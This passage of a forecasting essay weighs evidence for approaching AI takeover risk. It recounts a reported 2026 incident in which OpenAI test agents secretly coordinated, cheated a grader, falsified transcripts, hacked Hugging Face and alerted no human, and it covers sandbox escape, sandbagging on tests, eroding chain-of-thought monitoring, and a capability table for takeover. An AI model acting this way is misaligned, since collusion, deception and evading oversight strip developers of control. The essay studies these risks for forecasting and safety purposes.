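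The third objection is that other AIs would hinder a takeover. A forum post, *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, tentatively concludes that Karnofsky's picture leaves out geopolitics and the general messiness of the world. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that if roughly human-level AIs exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the weaker AIs will already be in the world when the stronger ones arrive. The leading developer may also not be far ahead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines a leading company with two rivals one month behind.

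Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries doesn't help if the AIs on all sides prefer to cooperate with each other. So the objection depends on whether AIs would report and resist one another's misbehavior. Until 2026, there was little evidence about this outside small experiments.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specific weakness, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened, based on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages.

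About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. In less than a week they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By July 12 they had reached some of the company's private database records and code. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an already public model whose cyber safeguards OpenAI had turned off for the test.

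The agents were trying to pass the test. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the practice programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, which pushed many agents toward cheating. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they expected a grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, and they hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have gotten a perfect score just by submitting their answers.

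Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 66 in getting shared infrastructure or passwords more broadly, and 21 in helping other agents. An AI assigned these labels, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully.

The coordination was more impressive than any single agent's work. One agent took over the notes of another that was running out of computing budget, then organized hundreds of others, sending about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. The agents invented mailboxes, signed messages and rules about who could change shared files. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn something. The system sometimes broke down. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, got no reply and went ahead.

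Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would have meant manipulating a person. But none alerted a human, and a search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. AIs from the same developer therefore did very little to check each other. This weakens the hope that rival AIs would stop a takeover, though it doesn't show how models from competing companies would behave.

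On the scale proposed by Stix and colleagues, the incident was probably a deviation, since it was over within days and caused no national-level damage. It also wasn't an attempted takeover. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts an AI as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts the plan will help bring about a takeover. These agents were trying to get a passing grade. The incident is strong evidence that copies can organize themselves without being told to, which Karnofsky had to assume, but much weaker evidence that they would do so to gain power. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had rewarded collaboration in some cases, which might explain part of their behavior.

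Cotra (2026) is more alarmed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She feels that the incident is "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover. She thinks that by about February 2027, frontier agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, meaning a group of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. These agents could tamper with the company's monitoring, recruit each new model and gradually gain control of the company, whose systems governments and armies might by then depend on.

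The 50% figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and it is mainly about how far agents' behavior has changed: how many cooperate, how ambitious their goals are and how much they deceive. One reader objected that most ways of seizing power wouldn't be available within six months, but another replied that Cotra expected only the first step by then. The second reader's interpretation seems right. The later steps depend on people continuing to hand over work and computing power without noticing the problem.

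### How much of each ability models have shown

The incident shows some of the seven abilities in action, while others have hardly been put to the test.

| Ability | Evidence from 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range planning | A time horizon of about a work week; projects in July that outlasted individual agents | Plans that last months while people try to stop them |
| Cyber offense | Agents got deep into a real company's systems in about two days | Success against the best-defended targets, such as armies |
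| Gaining resources | Agents got passwords and unauthorized internet access | A lasting supply of money and computing power |
| Surviving without human help | METR judged small rogue deployments plausible in early 2026 | Rogue deployments that people would struggle to shut down |
| Persuasion | Agents talked each other into giving up their own tasks | Success at recruiting people to help a rogue AI |
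| Coordination among copies | About 1,200 agents shared work for several days | Coordination that stays hidden from people |
| Physical action | None in the July incident | Control of robots, weapons or factories |

Survival looks like the biggest gap in models' ability to take over. During the attack on Hugging Face, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside ended their runs. The main coordinators were among them, and the attack had largely died down by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Agents that depend on their developer's machines can stop running without anyone having to defeat them. After examining four companies' internal models in early 2026, METR concluded that agents lacked the means to make a rogue deployment highly robust, but expected this to change substantially within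 months.

In July's attack, models carried out a complex cyber operation alone, which is the sign given earlier for the transition period. The sign for the imminent period is that models escape their developer's control and copy themselves. The attack met that sign only in part, because the agents got around their restrictions but still needed OpenAI's computers to run.

### Why forecasters watch automated research

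An AI wouldn't have to be good at research to take over. If many AIs held important positions in companies and armies, they might be able to do it together with only ordinary human skills. Research skill also isn't enough, since an excellent research model could be bad at deceiving people or unable to escape a well-guarded data center.

Forecasters still expect automated research to come first, because a large AI workforce can build successors that are better at whatever models do badly, such as persuasion or long-range planning. Karnofsky includes AI research among his six "tripwires", abilities that should trigger burdensome precautions. He chose it partly as a stand-in for risks from AI that can do research in many other fields.

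Automating research also gives AI more opportunity to take over. As people do less of the work, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company's superhuman AI researcher works against its developers while appearing to obey them.

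### Attempts to combine the evidence

TakeOverBench is a website run by two campaign groups, the Existential Risk Observatory and Pause AI. It matches public benchmarks to nine dangerous capabilities and links those capabilities to four ways AI might take over: with weapons of mass destruction, by persuasion, by improving itself, or through collusion among AIs in powerful positions. The weapons scenario requires seven of the capabilities, while the self-improvement scenario requires only skill at AI development.

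The rule for combining such scores matters as much as the scores. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has an 80% chance of being good enough at each of seven capabilities. If it needs all seven and the chances are independent, then:

chance of having all seven = 0.8^7 ≈ 21%

If all seven depend on the same general skill, the chance could be close to 80%. If there are four independent routes to takeover, each with a 21% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.79^4, or about 61%. The same evidence can support very different conclusions. TakeOverBench also has to rely on benchmarks that can be out of date within months, and it includes a scenario about collusion but doesn't list coordination among copies as a separate capability.

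EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* describes a mathematical model of a different question: how much of the AI labor that builds future AI will be uncooperative, meaning that it leaves later systems harder to oversee and correct. In the model, people and cooperative AI accidentally produce some uncooperative AI, which then produces more. Monitoring catches and fixes part of it, but evasion makes the rest harder to detect.

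On the central path, about 25% of the labor ends up uncooperative, compared with the 10% that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Either halving the rate of accidental production or making detection and repair three to six times as effective would bring the share just under 10%. In the typical failure, the share passes 20% once AI contributes ten times as much as people do to building AI, about 1.4 years after the two contributions are equal. In the fastest failures, it takes about five months.

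These numbers depend on the assumption that all misbehavior spreads from one generation of AI to the next, which isn't true today. If only a fraction of it ever does, the share of AI that is uncooperative stays small. The model also doesn't cover whether uncooperative AI could defeat an army or keep a power station running, so it is more useful for judging whether developers could lose control of AI research than whether AI could take control of the world.

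### Why good behavior and failed tests reveal so little

Capability is what a model could do if it tried, and propensity is how likely it is to try. Misbehavior is evidence of both, because an agent that breaks into a company has shown that it can and that it sometimes will. Good behavior is much weaker evidence about capability. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs that want to take over mostly behave well until they can win.

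Tests have a similar problem. A model's failure on an easy test is reassuring, but a pass doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. If a model passes those, he would assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous ability, because there would be no practical way left to rule it out. For takeover, even the hardest test would have to be a simulation.

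A model that recognizes a test can also fail it on purpose. The agents in July knew they were taking a test. They read the published paper about it, formed a theory of how the grader worked and ran experiments to learn more. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents falsified parts of the record of what they did. These falsifications were small trials meant to fool the grader, but people rely on the same records. The agents were trying to look successful, but a model could use the same skills to look weak.

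Suppose, for illustration, that a test detects a dangerous ability 90% of the time if the model tries its best, and wrongly reports it in 5% of models that lack it. Before the test, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability. The table shows how likely they should think this is if the model fails to show the ability on the test.

| Chance that a capable model fails on purpose | Probability that it has the ability, after a failed test |
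|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 19% |

In the last row, the failed test provides almost no information. Models that are better at planning and deception will probably also be better at recognizing tests, so this indicator is likely to be least reliable when models are closest to being able to take over.

People also increasingly need AI to check AI. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. EleutherAI expects observed misbehavior to usually rise with actual misbehavior, but in its simulations, every good path has a bad one that looks almost the same.

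Some evidence is harder for a model to fake. Developers can keep old models and examine them again with newer methods. EleutherAI found signs in Anthropic's published model reports that newer audits catch more misbehavior in the same model, which suggests that today's audits still miss some. A model would also find it difficult to hide skills it uses in its daily work, such as programming, without becoming less useful. And people can track a model's opportunities to take over without testing it. Stix and colleagues recommend looking at where an AI is deployed, what it can reach and what it is allowed to do. A list of the AI systems that can start training runs, move money or control weapons would show how much access a takeover attempt could start with, even if every model on the list were pretending to be weaker than it is.

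## Watch what developers say and do

The imminent period begins when a leading developer thinks its current or next model has at least a one-in-ten chance of being takeover-capable. Developers don't publish these estimates, and people within a company may disagree about them, so outsiders have to infer them from what the company says and what it is willing to give up.

Public statements are the weakest evidence, because a chief executive can say that superintelligence is close without losing anything. A formal declaration that a model has crossed a risk threshold is stronger evidence, because the company's own rules then call for extra safeguards. Stopping a training run is stronger still, because the company immediately loses money and time.

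Cost matters because a company is less likely to spend money acting on something it doesn't believe. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer expects a takeover-capable model soon. The chances in this table are illustrative.

| What the developer does | Chance if it expects such a model | Chance if it doesn't | The official's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says publicly that superintelligence is near | 80% | 50% | 29% |
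| Stops its most advanced training for six months while rivals continue | 20% | 2% | 71% |
| Doesn't stop for six months | 80% | 98% | 17% |

The missing pause hardly changes the official's view, since most developers that were alarmed wouldn't pause for that long either.

An expensive action shows that a company is worried, but not what it is worried about. A company that stops training after its agents break into someone else's computers may just want to repair its sandboxes. So we also need to ask whether the company would have done the same if it expected only more hacking incidents and bad publicity.

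### What company leaders say

OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that internal results led him to strongly expect that AI could keep progressing at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. He expects jumps in ability over the next few years that are at least as large as the recent ones. He also believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

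Part of his concern is that OpenAI is losing its main way of checking what models intend. The company reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and avoids training on that text so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. But models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out any reasoning at all. If monitoring fails, a developer could train a takeover-capable model without knowing it.

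Outsiders can't see the internal results, but Pachocki does describe a tradeoff. OpenAI thinks it could make its models better at mathematics research by concentrating on it, but gives this low priority because self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. That tradeoff makes the essay somewhat better evidence than a prediction alone. Still, "the next few years" could mean several generations of models, so the essay doesn't show that OpenAI gives its next model a one-in-ten chance of being takeover-capable.

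OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 also suggests a wait of more than one generation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as a system that could set its own research questions with less human input. A target isn't a forecast, since companies also use targets to motivate staff and attract recruits. March 2028 is 15 months away as of December 2026, but that doesn't make the next six months safe. If OpenAI thought it had even odds of success by then, and the chance was the same every month, the probability of success within the first six months would be:

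1 − 0.5^(6/15) ≈ 24%

The true figure would probably be lower, because the chance should rise as the missing pieces come together.

Leaders at Google DeepMind give similar dates. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years and keeps moving the estimate closer. In November, according to Digg, co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028. Legg had already named a date of around 2028 in a 2011 blog post, so Google's latest internal models probably influenced his forecast less than it seems. A change in someone's forecast is usually better evidence of what they have just seen than the forecast itself.

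Statements about recursive self-improvement are even harder to interpret. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to better models, and others only for AI that works fully autonomously. Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improved its Grok models. His statement could have been true for years under the looser definition, and he gave no measurement that anyone could check.

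### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to preserve human control while continuing to build smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

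Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the common measure, and would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki had also suggested perplexity a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to those that don't.

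Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair so far, because a limit with no number and no penalty can't stop anyone. The proposal does show that OpenAI's leaders want to be seen planning for superintelligence, and people who thought it was decades away would have less reason to negotiate over it now, but the leaders have given up almost nothing by making the proposal.

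It would become much stronger evidence if OpenAI named a first limit that one of its next models might reach, such as a loss value in the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. A binding limit in that range would delay the company's own products, while one far beyond it would not affect them for years.

### Formal declarations of risk

The three leading developers each have a threshold for AI that automates or accelerates AI research. For comparison, Clymer, Duan and colleagues, most of whom work outside the leading companies, came up with two thresholds of their own at a 2025 workshop.

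| Who set the threshold | What has to be true | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | Anthropic's public August report put the pace below a doubling; METR finds it plausible that the July models crossed the line |
| OpenAI | Improvements take a fifth as long as in 2024, over several generations of models | No declaration known |
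| Google DeepMind | AI could fully automate a team working on AI capabilities at about the same total cost | No declaration known |
| Clymer and colleagues, first threshold | Giving up AI agents would cost a company more productivity than laying off half its engineers and researchers | Depends on the estimate of uplift |
| Clymer and colleagues, second threshold | With little human help, AI agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run | Unknown |

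Of the three companies' thresholds, OpenAI's gives warning last, because several generations of models have to arrive quickly before anyone can say it has been met. Anthropic's doubling should come much sooner.

Clymer and colleagues' first threshold probably comes even sooner. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive, a company that gave it up would lose 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of its research labor. Laying off a random half of the staff would reduce that labor by at most about 50%. Any uplift above 2 therefore meets the threshold, and the most defensible estimates for mid-2026 were between 2 and 3. On Greenblatt's lower figure of 1.55, the company would lose only 35%, which is below the threshold.

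Clymer and colleagues thought that by their second threshold, developers should be promptly telling their governments about any catastrophic risks that emerge, and should have security that can stop well-resourced attackers and the AI itself from stealing their software. They warned that most of these safety practices take more than two years to prepare. They didn't intend the thresholds to trigger action automatically.

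Developers risk more by making declarations than by giving speeches, partly because some declarations are now subject to law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the catastrophic risks regulated by California's transparency act and the systemic risks regulated by the EU's AI Act. It applies mainly to released models, and in some cases to internal ones that might get around oversight. The California law also bars large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

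The clearest declaration so far is about hacking. On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. The company immediately tightened security around the model, and about four weeks later began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra. Kahn reports that it is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. But cyber offense is only one of the abilities a takeover would need, and OpenAI judged the model safe enough to sell.

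OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were theoretical. Old rules may well need replacing, but a company that can rewrite a threshold just as its models reach it can easily avoid what the threshold requires. Anyone using declarations as a sign should save each version of the framework and check new models against the old wording too.

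Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows that a developer's declaration can rest on little evidence. Models had outgrown many of the automatic tests, and the company based its determination about automated AI research largely on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR criticized this survey when it reviewed the report.

A sample that small can easily miss a minority view. If a tenth of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model was over the line, a random group of 16 would have had about a 19% chance (0.9^16) of including none of them. The staff also knew that a "yes" could oblige their employer to do expensive work. A better test would be to take AI away from a few randomly chosen teams for a week and measure how much less they got done. This would be expensive, but it would come close to directly measuring Clymer and colleagues' first threshold.

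### Pauses in training

OpenAI announced its first pause, the two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, on August 18, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research.

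OpenAI later published data that make it possible to check part of that cost. In the week after the new restrictions of August 7, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If s is the share of these chips that Astra-class models had before, then:

0.85 × 0.592 × s = 0.172 × (1 − s), so s ≈ 25%

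The total therefore fell by about 0.15 × 0.592 × 25%, or roughly 2%. Researchers found other uses for nearly all the chips. The restriction delayed OpenAI's best model but did little to slow its training overall. The total fell much more sharply in July, when OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments.

A company that later pauses its most capable model can make the same substitution, using the chips to improve smaller models, run experiments or serve customers. The announcement of a pause is therefore much more informative if it includes figures for all the company's computing.

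The second pause, which followed an agent's escape from a training sandbox, covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI says it lasted from September 20 to October 1. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported it almost a week after it began, so even a company's decision to stop training its best models may take days to reach the public. OpenAI also said it expected to have to pause again.

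On September 28, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. The announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, a bad time to have no new model to sell. The delay was still short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

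Safety may not have been OpenAI's only motive for slowing down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman discussed a joint pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September. At about the same time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of computing power loses less by pausing training, because it can use the chips to serve customers. OpenAI may also have wanted to keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

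The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI took its models' misbehavior seriously, but weaker evidence that it expected a takeover-capable model. Both followed specific containment failures and ended within two weeks. A company in the transition period would also have good reason to pause in those circumstances. Stronger evidence would be a developer stopping a run without a recent incident and giving the next model's expected abilities as the reason. OpenAI's decision to hold its largest run until it had more evidence of alignment comes closest.

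### Why Anthropic might not pause even if it were alarmed

Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed the company to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company would now slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks pausing alone would achieve little beyond changing who is in the lead.

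Under the old policy, the lack of a pause was some evidence that Anthropic considered its safeguards adequate. Now the company might keep training even if it were very worried, so its continued training is much weaker evidence of what it expects. In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report. The company could have made that judgement about safeguards even if it expected very dangerous models soon.

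Verification would make the sign useful again. Anthropic wants to develop ways for companies to confirm that rivals have stopped, but training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Companies that let inspectors into their data centers would give up secrets and control they have always protected, so several companies would probably agree to this only if they expected the next models to be very dangerous or a government forced them to.

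### Models kept in-house and changes in security

A developer would probably use a strong model internally in both the transition period and the imminent period. The two periods might differ in whether the developer guards that model against the most capable states.

OpenAI has used strong models internally before selling them. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used what it learned to build new tests. A careful company would treat any new product that was more persistent than the last this way. The episode also shows that a developer may learn what its model can do only after staff start using it, so its expectations can be wrong for months.

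OpenAI has since put a lot of work into security:

- It isolates the code that models write from its other systems.
- It cuts higher-risk work off from the internet.
- It has its own models attack these defenses continuously.
- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Most of this keeps the model from escaping. Protection against states also requires keeping thieves out, and the evidence suggests developers' defences are weak there. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in November that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano thought the intruders had enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms.

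On this evidence, neither company guards its models against the most capable states. Either may still expect a takeover-capable model. Christiano thinks the security problems would take at least several months to fix, and possibly six to 12, so a company that became alarmed in September would still have weak security in December. Outsiders can look for early steps toward better security, such as large contracts for isolated data centers, vetting of staff by intelligence agencies, or rules that only a few dozen people may handle the weights.

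### What governments do

Governments can see things the public can't, so their behavior is also evidence. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described in October. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

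Government access before release shows that officials think a new model could be dangerous, but 30 days before release is late if the developer has already used the model for months. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues found that the US and UK testing institutes assessed models only before external deployment and could not track those used internally. If a government demanded access before a company's own staff could use a model, that would show it was worried about AI research itself. Stationing officials inside a company or taking charge of guarding its weights would be an even stronger sign.

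Public statements by politicians are less useful. Condon reports that President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, and then said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown and wants to stay ahead of China. A government can decline to slow AI development because it sees no danger or because it fears losing a race, and outsiders can't tell which. Officials may also act without saying so. Axios notes that details of the federal review process were unpublished in August.

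### Whether companies are exaggerating to raise money

Many people discount everything AI companies say about powerful models, because a company that seems close to building superintelligence can raise more money. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Even warnings can work as advertising, because calling a product too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive. Critics accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing over its Mythos model.

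This is a good reason to discount forecasts by company leaders, but not to ignore them. In Todd's comparison, the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while most outsiders expected too little progress.

The objection is less convincing when a company's behavior could hurt its business. Investors don't usually reward a company for delaying a model the day before its developer conference, or for admitting that its agents misused government websites. Hype also doesn't easily explain why companies sometimes hide alarming facts. Kahn reports that OpenAI failed to disclose that a group of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was less alarming than the private one.

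Companies gain from exaggerating how capable their next model will be, but they have strong reasons to understate the danger. Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold can force them to buy security and delay products, and admitting that it might be uncontrollable invites lawsuits and regulation. OpenAI's statement that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely is therefore more credible than its statement that it is making strong progress toward an automated researcher.

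The best check is to ask people who don't profit from the claims, though they disagree. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that AI has helped to build its successors for years. He said that attempts to have models improve AI systems by themselves had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps. Geoffrey Hinton, who did pioneering work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, warned in November that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026).

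Christiano gave the most specific warning. He is only partly an outsider, since he runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, but recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee. Speaking as a private citizen at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military.

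A week later, he told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the next 12 months carried perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence if development doesn't slow, and a risk of takeover closer to 10% than to 1%. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. That proposal is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch, since it would hurt the company whose foundation he helps oversee. He admits that few people share his view.

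If a leading developer agreed with him, the imminent period might already have begun, depending on when in the year the danger would come. Suppose one developer accounts for the whole one-in-three chance and trains four models that year. If each model has the same chance of being the developer's first superintelligent one, given that the earlier ones weren't, that chance is about 10%, and there is an 18% chance that it will be the current model or the next. If the chance instead doubles with each model, from 2.5% to 5%, 10% and 20%, the chance that it will be one of those two is only about 7%.

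The one-in-ten line falls between those two results. Both may be too low, since a model might not need to be superintelligent to take over, and both would be too high for a developer that thinks Christiano overestimates the speed of progress. A company could remove most of this guesswork by publishing, before each large training run, its probability that the resulting model will be able to take over.

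## Read the economy and the markets

Outsiders who don't trust what AI companies disclose can look at what happens outside them. If AI is becoming transformative, AI companies' revenue should rise early, because customers can pay for a model as soon as it comes out. Investment should rise at about the same time or earlier, because companies build data centers for the sales they expect.

Productivity, or output per hour of work, takes longer to rise because other firms have to reorganize around AI before they gain much from it. Their productivity may even dip at first, because staff spend hours on changes that don't yet produce anything to sell. Labor's share of income should fall once firms use AI to replace workers more than to help them. Growth in total output should speed up last, since that requires AI to do a large share of the work in most industries.

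Financial markets could move before any of these, because prices there depend on what investors expect.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that computing and AI would soon push economic growth past a point after which it would keep accelerating. He set that point at 20% a year.

His model has two inputs, labor and fast-improving "information capital", such as computers and software. The outcome depends on how easily firms can substitute one for the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If this elasticity is below 1, labor becomes the bottleneck and growth slows. If it is exactly 1, growth settles at a steady rate. If it is above 1, information capital earns a growing share of income, and growth keeps speeding up because the economy can produce more information capital but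 not more workers.

In one simulation, Nordhaus held labor constant, let information capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth exploded after about 70 years. Workers' share of income fell toward zero, but wages still rose very fast because total output was enormous. A falling labor share therefore doesn't necessarily mean workers are getting poorer.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* applies three of these six tests to current data and adds other series, including interest rates and electricity, for a total of 12 indicators.

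| What should happen near a singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford's grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can easily replace labor with capital | Unclear, since the elasticity was close to 1 | Left out as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but about a century from the singularity | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Left out because the ratio could go either way |
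| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Yes, but more than a century away | Mild on two measures, strong on one |
| Official figures miss a lot of productivity growth | No | Left out as too hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and at that pace it would not reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his simulation, until around 2100. In a forum discussion of the published version, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objected that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very opinionated model of technological change. Extending old trends could also miss a takeoff that begins only once AI can do most of what workers do, because earlier data may contain no sign of it.

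Stanford grades each indicator by comparing it with the range of values that would be normal if its level around 2010 had persisted. A value in the top fifth of that range counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one in the top twentieth counts as strong evidence. On July 1, 2026, six indicators were graded neutral, four mild and two strong. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

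Six of the 12 series reached at least "mild", compared with the two or three expected by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. But many of the series overlap, and the method counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. The two strong grades went to capital's share of income and to the share of software and research in companies' assets, both of which the lab describes as continuing their historical upward trend. Growth in output and productivity, where a break would be much harder to dismiss, showed none.

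### Why interest rates should rise

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise sharply if investors expect transformative AI, whether they expect it to go well or badly. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon, and when people save less, borrowers have to pay higher rates.

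The simplest version of the argument uses the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. Impatience and the risk of death both raise ρ, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending between years. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. The real rate is then 2% if consumption grows 1% a year, and 31% if it grows 30% a year.

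Investors are unlikely to be certain of 30% growth, however, and a small chance of it has a much smaller effect. With a real rate of 2%, a bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in ten years is worth about 82 cents today. With a rate of 31%, it is worth 4.5 cents. If investors see a 10% chance that the boom starts now and lasts all ten years, the bond is worth:

0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 4.5 ≈ 74 cents

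That is a real rate of 3%. The table extends the example to other probabilities.

| Chance of 30% growth for the next ten years | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 8.4% |
| 100% | 31% |

A 10% chance of extinction within the ten years would raise the rate to 3.1%, nearly the same effect as a 10% chance of the boom. So even if every investor recognized the 10% chance of a takeover-capable model that marks the imminent period, and assumed such a model would kill everyone, the ten-year rate would rise by only about one percentage point.

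EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reports an actual yield of 2.91% on December 2. On these assumptions, investors don't give even odds to explosive growth over the next decade. But we can't tell from the yield whether they put the chance at zero or 10%, because nobody knows to within a percentage point what the yield would be without AI. The same yield reached 4% during the dot-com boom, which didn't lead to explosive growth.

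### Objections to the interest-rate argument

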